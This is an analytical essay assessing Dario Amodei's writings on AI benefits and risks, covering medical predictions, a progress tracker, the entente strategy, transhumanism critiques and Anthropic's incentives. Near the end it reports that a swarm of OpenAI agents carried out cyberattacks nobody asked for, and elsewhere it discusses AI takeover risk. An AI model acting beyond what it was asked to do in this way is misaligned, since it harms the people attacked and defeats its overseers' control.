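Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research first. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6. The others require other abilities, such as laboratory skills or managing a long project. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

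*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AI research may be automated early. It argues that AI researchers are expensive and face little regulation, and that the field can tolerate many bad ideas since its progress depends on the best ones. A commenter adds, in Amodei's favour, that a cure for cancer is worth far more to humanity than it adds to the economy.

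The comment defends Amodei's chapters on health well, since they never claim that medicine will produce most of AI's economic value. It is a weaker defence of his chapter on poverty, where growth is the goal. The objection about timing stands even if he is right about every disease. His definition of powerful AI already implies mass automation of computer work, yet he discusses work last. If Erdil and Barnett are right, many people will lose their jobs before they see the cures, and that could change how they vote on AI and whether they trust its medicines.

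### What has happened by December 2026

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI can now do. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

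The two proofs support both Amodei's method and his definition. His method implies that mathematics should speed up early, because mathematicians don't need cells, patients or permits and can check a proof as soon as it exists. But the proofs meet only part of one of the six properties in his definition, and they are weak evidence about fields where the other limiting factors are strong.

Medicine has moved much more slowly. In August 2026, Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, although investors had put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Amodei wrote that month that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Some people on social media credited AI with a Moderna cancer vaccine. Its developers used machine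 learning, but the first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the laboratory work had started years earlier.

The lack of an approved drug is weaker evidence against Amodei than it seems, because drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through trials and approval. Even an excellent drug that entered trials at the end of 2022 would come out in about 2030. The contrast with protein structures is more informative. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a large, clean public database to learn from and a way to check its answers. Transformer points out that cancer researchers have neither, and that a biopsy captures a tumour at only one moment, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. Powerful AI could design experiments to fill such gaps, but the experiments would still take time.

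### When does the clock start?

Nobody can yet score the essay's main predictions, because Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability, held for "only a year or two longer". On that timeline, it would arrive in 2027 or 2028, and the prediction period would end between 2032 and 2038.

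Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". Taken literally, this means between 2031 and 2036, counting from September 2026. The 2024 essay gave the same dates, imagining its medical advances arriving "7-12 years from now", but only if AI came quickly. The new sentence drops that condition, so a reader could reasonably hold him to 2036 even if powerful AI came in 2033. The 2026 essay also proposed that companies slow down, which would presumably delay powerful AI.

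He still writes "could", so the new sentence is not a firm forecast. But testing a scenario like this requires knowing when its timeline starts, and Amodei has never named an event that would mark the start. His definition doesn't identify one either, since an AI may prove famous theorems long before it can run a laboratory better than any human.

AI Progress Tracker tries to measure progress anyway. It divides the essay into 18 predictions, gives each a score from 0 to 100, and takes the average, which was 17.9 on 30 November 2026. Infectious disease had the highest score, at 31, and economic growth in developing countries the lowest, at 5. Every Monday a script collects news about science, health and policy, and an AI model checks it against fixed rules:

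- A score rises only if AI played a direct, named part and there is solid evidence, such as a peer-reviewed result, a regulator's decision or a product already in use.
- A score falls on equally solid evidence that things have got worse, whether or not AI was involved.
- Announcements, funding rounds, animal studies, opinion pieces and predictions never count.
- A score moves by at most 3 points at a time, and no more than once a week.

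These rules are a sensible defence against hype, and the site publishes every change with its source. But the site describes the scores as judgments, not measurements, and there is no natural unit for saying that the world is 20% of the way to curing most mental illness. The rules also treat setbacks and improvements unequally. The infectious disease score fell by 2 points because of the measles setback, which had nothing to do with AI, but an equally large improvement without AI would not have raised it.

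No score could test Amodei's claim before powerful AI arrives. Until then, both he and his critics would expect a low average, and a high one would show that the world had improved without the technology he thought it needed. His tenfold estimate for major discoveries in biology is easier to test early, because biologists could agree now on what counts as a major discovery and start keeping a list.

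## Tone, omissions and the charge of propaganda

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so readers may suspect that his essay on AI's benefits is an advertisement. He raises this himself near the start, where Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic have said little about benefits and will continue to talk mostly about risks:

- **Leverage.** Market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, but people can still change how large the risks are.
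- **Propaganda.** AI companies that praise AI can seem to be distracting people from its dangers. He also thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is investors' slang for promoting what you own.
- **Grandiosity.** He dislikes AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- **Science fiction.** Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes claims seem unreal, and it brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

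He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people also need hope. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough," he writes.

### How the essay keeps its tone, and where it slips

Amodei guards against sounding like a salesman mainly by admitting what he doesn't know. He says he has not followed neuroscience closely in recent years, and he labels his growth figures a "dream scenario". He also thanks seven reviewers by name and credits some of them with particular points. In one footnote he passes on an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that companies such as Walmart may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. However, readers can't tell from the list of reviewers which of them agreed with his conclusions.

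Amodei also leaves out mind uploading, the idea of copying a human brain into software. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle, but expects it to take longer than the 5 to 10 years his essay covers.

Amodei's tone slips mostly when he speculates about the distant future. He suggests that people might live long enough to reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends their lives faster than they age. Benjamin Riley (2024) writes in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* that he started laughing maniacally at about that line. Amodei also imagines an economy that runs on "Whuffie points", a currency from a Cory Doctorow novel, without explaining the reference.

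The essay's ending breaks Amodei's rules more openly. He expects many people to be "literally moved to tears" and calls the future he describes "a thing of transcendent beauty". He retells the plot of *The Player of Games*, a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a man from a peaceful society called the Culture defeats a brutal emperor at the game that determines who leads the empire. In a footnote, he admits he is breaking his rule about science fiction.

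The novel is a bigger problem than tone, because Amodei uses it to support his claim that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even though Banks chose to make the emperor lose. Amodei also argues that fairness and cooperation attract allies in a way that destructive impulses do not. But this fits poorly with his earlier view that the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely.

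### Does hope motivate people?

Psychologists have tested something close to Amodei's claim about hope, with mixed results. In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Julian Fernando and colleagues reported three studies of how people respond to visions of an ideal society. Prompting people to think about such a society strengthened their intentions to criticise and change their own.

In *Positive Fantasies About Idealized Futures Sap Energy*, Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen (2011) reported four experiments in which they asked some people to imagine a wish coming true. On physiological and behavioural measures, these people had less energy than others who questioned the wished-for future or had negative or neutral fantasies.

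The two results may be compatible. In their third study, Fernando and colleagues found evidence that a utopia motivates people when they imagine it and then compare it with their own society. A vision without that comparison may work more like the pleasant daydreams in the other experiments. Neither team tested essays about AI, and intending to change society is much weaker evidence than trying to change it.

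Amodei makes this comparison when discussing health, where he describes slow experiments and clinical trials in detail. He doesn't make it for the risk of AI escaping human control, because he assumes people have already dealt with that risk. If the comparison is what motivates people, his essay probably does more to build support for faster clinical trials than for safer AI.

### A filtered view

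A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected to what Anthropic had chosen to publish. The commenter suspected that Amodei had asked which of his beliefs would build a positive story about AI, when he should have asked which ones ordinary people most needed to know. The essay was easier for the public to read than anything Anthropic had published about human extinction. The commenter said that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on the company's website or Amodei's, and that "existential" appeared only a few times. Anthropic preferred to write about "catastrophic" risks, a term that also covers far smaller disasters.

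Others in the thread defended Amodei. One pointed out that he had mentioned existential risk as a serious possibility in written testimony to Congress and had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another replied that the essay deliberately sets misalignment aside, and that writing for a large audience leaves little room for nuance. The commenter answered that this could explain one essay but not a pattern across everything Anthropic had published.

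The testimony and the signature are good evidence that Amodei was not hiding his beliefs. But few people read congressional testimony, so the complaint about what the public was likely to see is still valid. His argument about leverage strengthens that complaint, because if warnings do more good than promises, his most readable essay should have been about the risks.

He published that essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, 15 months later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei covers AI systems with hostile goals, terrorists who use AI, governments or companies that seize power with it, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. He writes that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together are "a recipe for existential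 danger". The essay is a late answer to the complaint that he had written nothing readable on these risks.

Others thought Amodei was still softening the message. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, considered Amodei's essay good in many respects and came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic. But he found the phrase "autonomy risks" far too mild for the possibility that AI takes over and everyone dies. He also thought the essay misrepresented people who are more worried than Amodei. Amodei wrote that their argument assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Mowshowitz replied that power is useful for almost any goal or mixture of goals, so the argument doesn't need that assumption.

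Mowshowitz also quoted Harlan Stewart, a critic who noticed a change in the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic said people should act as though AI might be very hard to make safe until they had enough evidence that it was not. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Stewart's point is more serious than the complaint about wording, because the two standards lead to different actions when the evidence is unclear.

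Amodei's concern about tone also leads him to be unfair. In 2024 he criticised AI leaders for sounding religious or like science fiction when they described a wonderful future. In 2026 he made the same criticism of people who warned about a terrible one, though his own essay opens with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*. An argument can sound like science fiction and still be right. Amodei's prediction of 150-year lifespans could be dismissed for the same reason.

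### The entente strategy

Leaving out the risks weakens Amodei's argument most when he proposes the entente strategy. His coalition of democracies would gain its lead by "scaling quickly", securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would also use AI to become militarily superior. Eventually, its rivals would be better off accepting a share of the benefits than continuing to compete.

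Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called this a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark argues that both sides lose if either builds human-level AI before anyone can control it. He expects this to happen because researchers are closer to building such AI than to controlling it. He also thinks that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners on safety.

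Amodei can't defend the entente strategy by saying that his essay assumes aligned AI. Democracies would have to follow the strategy before powerful AI exists, when alignment may still be unsolved, and a race could make it harder to solve.

A reader's comment under Tegmark's post identified what the two men may really disagree about: whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than authoritarian rule that never ends. The commenter guessed that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more likely than a disaster caused by AI, unless somebody intervenes. A simple model shows why this matters. Give a good future a value of 1, loss of control a value of 0, and lasting authoritarian rule a value of *a*, somewhere between them. If *r* is the chance of losing control and *d* is the chance that democracies lead when control holds, then

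value of a policy = (1 − r) × (d + (1 − d) × a)

Suppose that racing gives r = 0.5 and d = 0.9, while restraint gives r = 0.2 and d = 0.5 (all four numbers are invented). Racing is then better if *a* is below about 0.14, and restraint is better above that. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship almost as bad as extinction would therefore race. But if racing gives r = 0.9, which is closer to Tegmark's view, restraint is better whatever the value of *a*.

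Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could build human-level AI only after giving numerical guarantees of safety. The United States and China would later press other countries to adopt similar rules. He believes tool AI can provide almost everything people want from AI, and cites the Nobel Prize for work on protein structures.

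If Amodei is right about biology, though, progress with tool AI would be much slower than he hopes. His estimate of a tenfold speedup depends on AI that can do or direct nearly everything biologists do. Tegmark thinks it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for such AI. That delay is reasonable if it avoids extinction, but much of the harm would fall on people who are ill now.

Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark's view on how fast AI should advance. In January 2026 he still called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling for a slowdown, because AI had become much better at helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought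 even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei has not accepted the rest of Tegmark's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he proposes legal speed limits on self-improving AI. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise argues that democracies must lead. Amodei still wants the coalition to lead, but he no longer relies on racing to achieve this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

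### Whose good future?

Other critics object to the future Amodei wants. He predicts "biological freedom", in which people fully control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. Émile Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, considers this a less strange-sounding name for "morphological freedom", a transhumanist term for a right to transform oneself radically. Torres argues that Amodei talks about curing disease to win over the public, and that his real aim is to replace the human condition with a posthuman one. Riley is harsher, calling techno-optimism "digital eugenics" in his title.

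The essay supports part of Torres's reading. Amodei wants people to choose "what they want to become", hopes they can live as long as they like, and expects better cognitive abilities and more frequent moments of transcendence. The writer Erik Davis (2026) calls this "a soft transhumanism", which seems fair.

But Amodei states these hopes openly, so they are poor evidence of a trick. He also doesn't write that anything should replace humanity. Most of his medical predictions are about disease, and his examples of the biological freedom gained so far are birth control, fertility treatment and weight management. A person can want all of these advances without wanting to become posthuman.

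The word "eugenics" is misleading if it suggests coercion. Amodei writes that forcing people to accept new technology would be wrong, and he wants everyone to have access to it. But he expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease and perhaps most mental illness. He acknowledges that screening for complex traits will be controversial, guesses that most people would support it for severe mental illness, and moves on. He also lists "low-functioning autism" and intellectual disabilities among problems that give people a very low quality of life. Some disabled people would dispute that judgment, and even voluntary screening could leave them with less support if fewer children were born with their conditions.

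Amodei concedes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". Yet he suggests that many different attempts to imagine a good world would produce roughly the same one. Such agreement is plausible on ending child deaths from malaria, but much less so on embryo screening or an American-led military coalition.

### The author's interest

Amodei discloses his job in his second sentence, so readers can discount what he says. But they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it, or what he left out. The omissions were the LessWrong commenter's main concern.

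Amodei's figures for cancer, lifespan and growth in poor countries all turn out too hopeful when checked. This is weak evidence of bias, because if errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all three would be too hopeful one time in eight. An enthusiast with no shares in an AI company might have made the same mistakes.

Amodei's commercial interest doesn't always favour optimism, because warnings can also make a product seem powerful. Quartz described his January 2026 warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital", and Davis notes that cynics dismissed the September essay as hype for a share sale. But if commercial interest explains hopeful and frightening essays equally well, it gives no reason to believe or doubt either kind.

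Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which made these suspicions harder to avoid. All its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so Amodei would keep only a fifth of any gain, though that would still be an enormous amount of money. He also has an interest in keeping control of the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the founders can give the shares away without losing control of most votes.

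A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its disclosures or pledges, and Anthropic's record of making them is mixed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Later that month, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. Anthropic could lose revenue and part of its lead during a long delay, so accepting one would be good evidence that he means his warnings, but much weaker evidence that his hopes for medicine are realistic.
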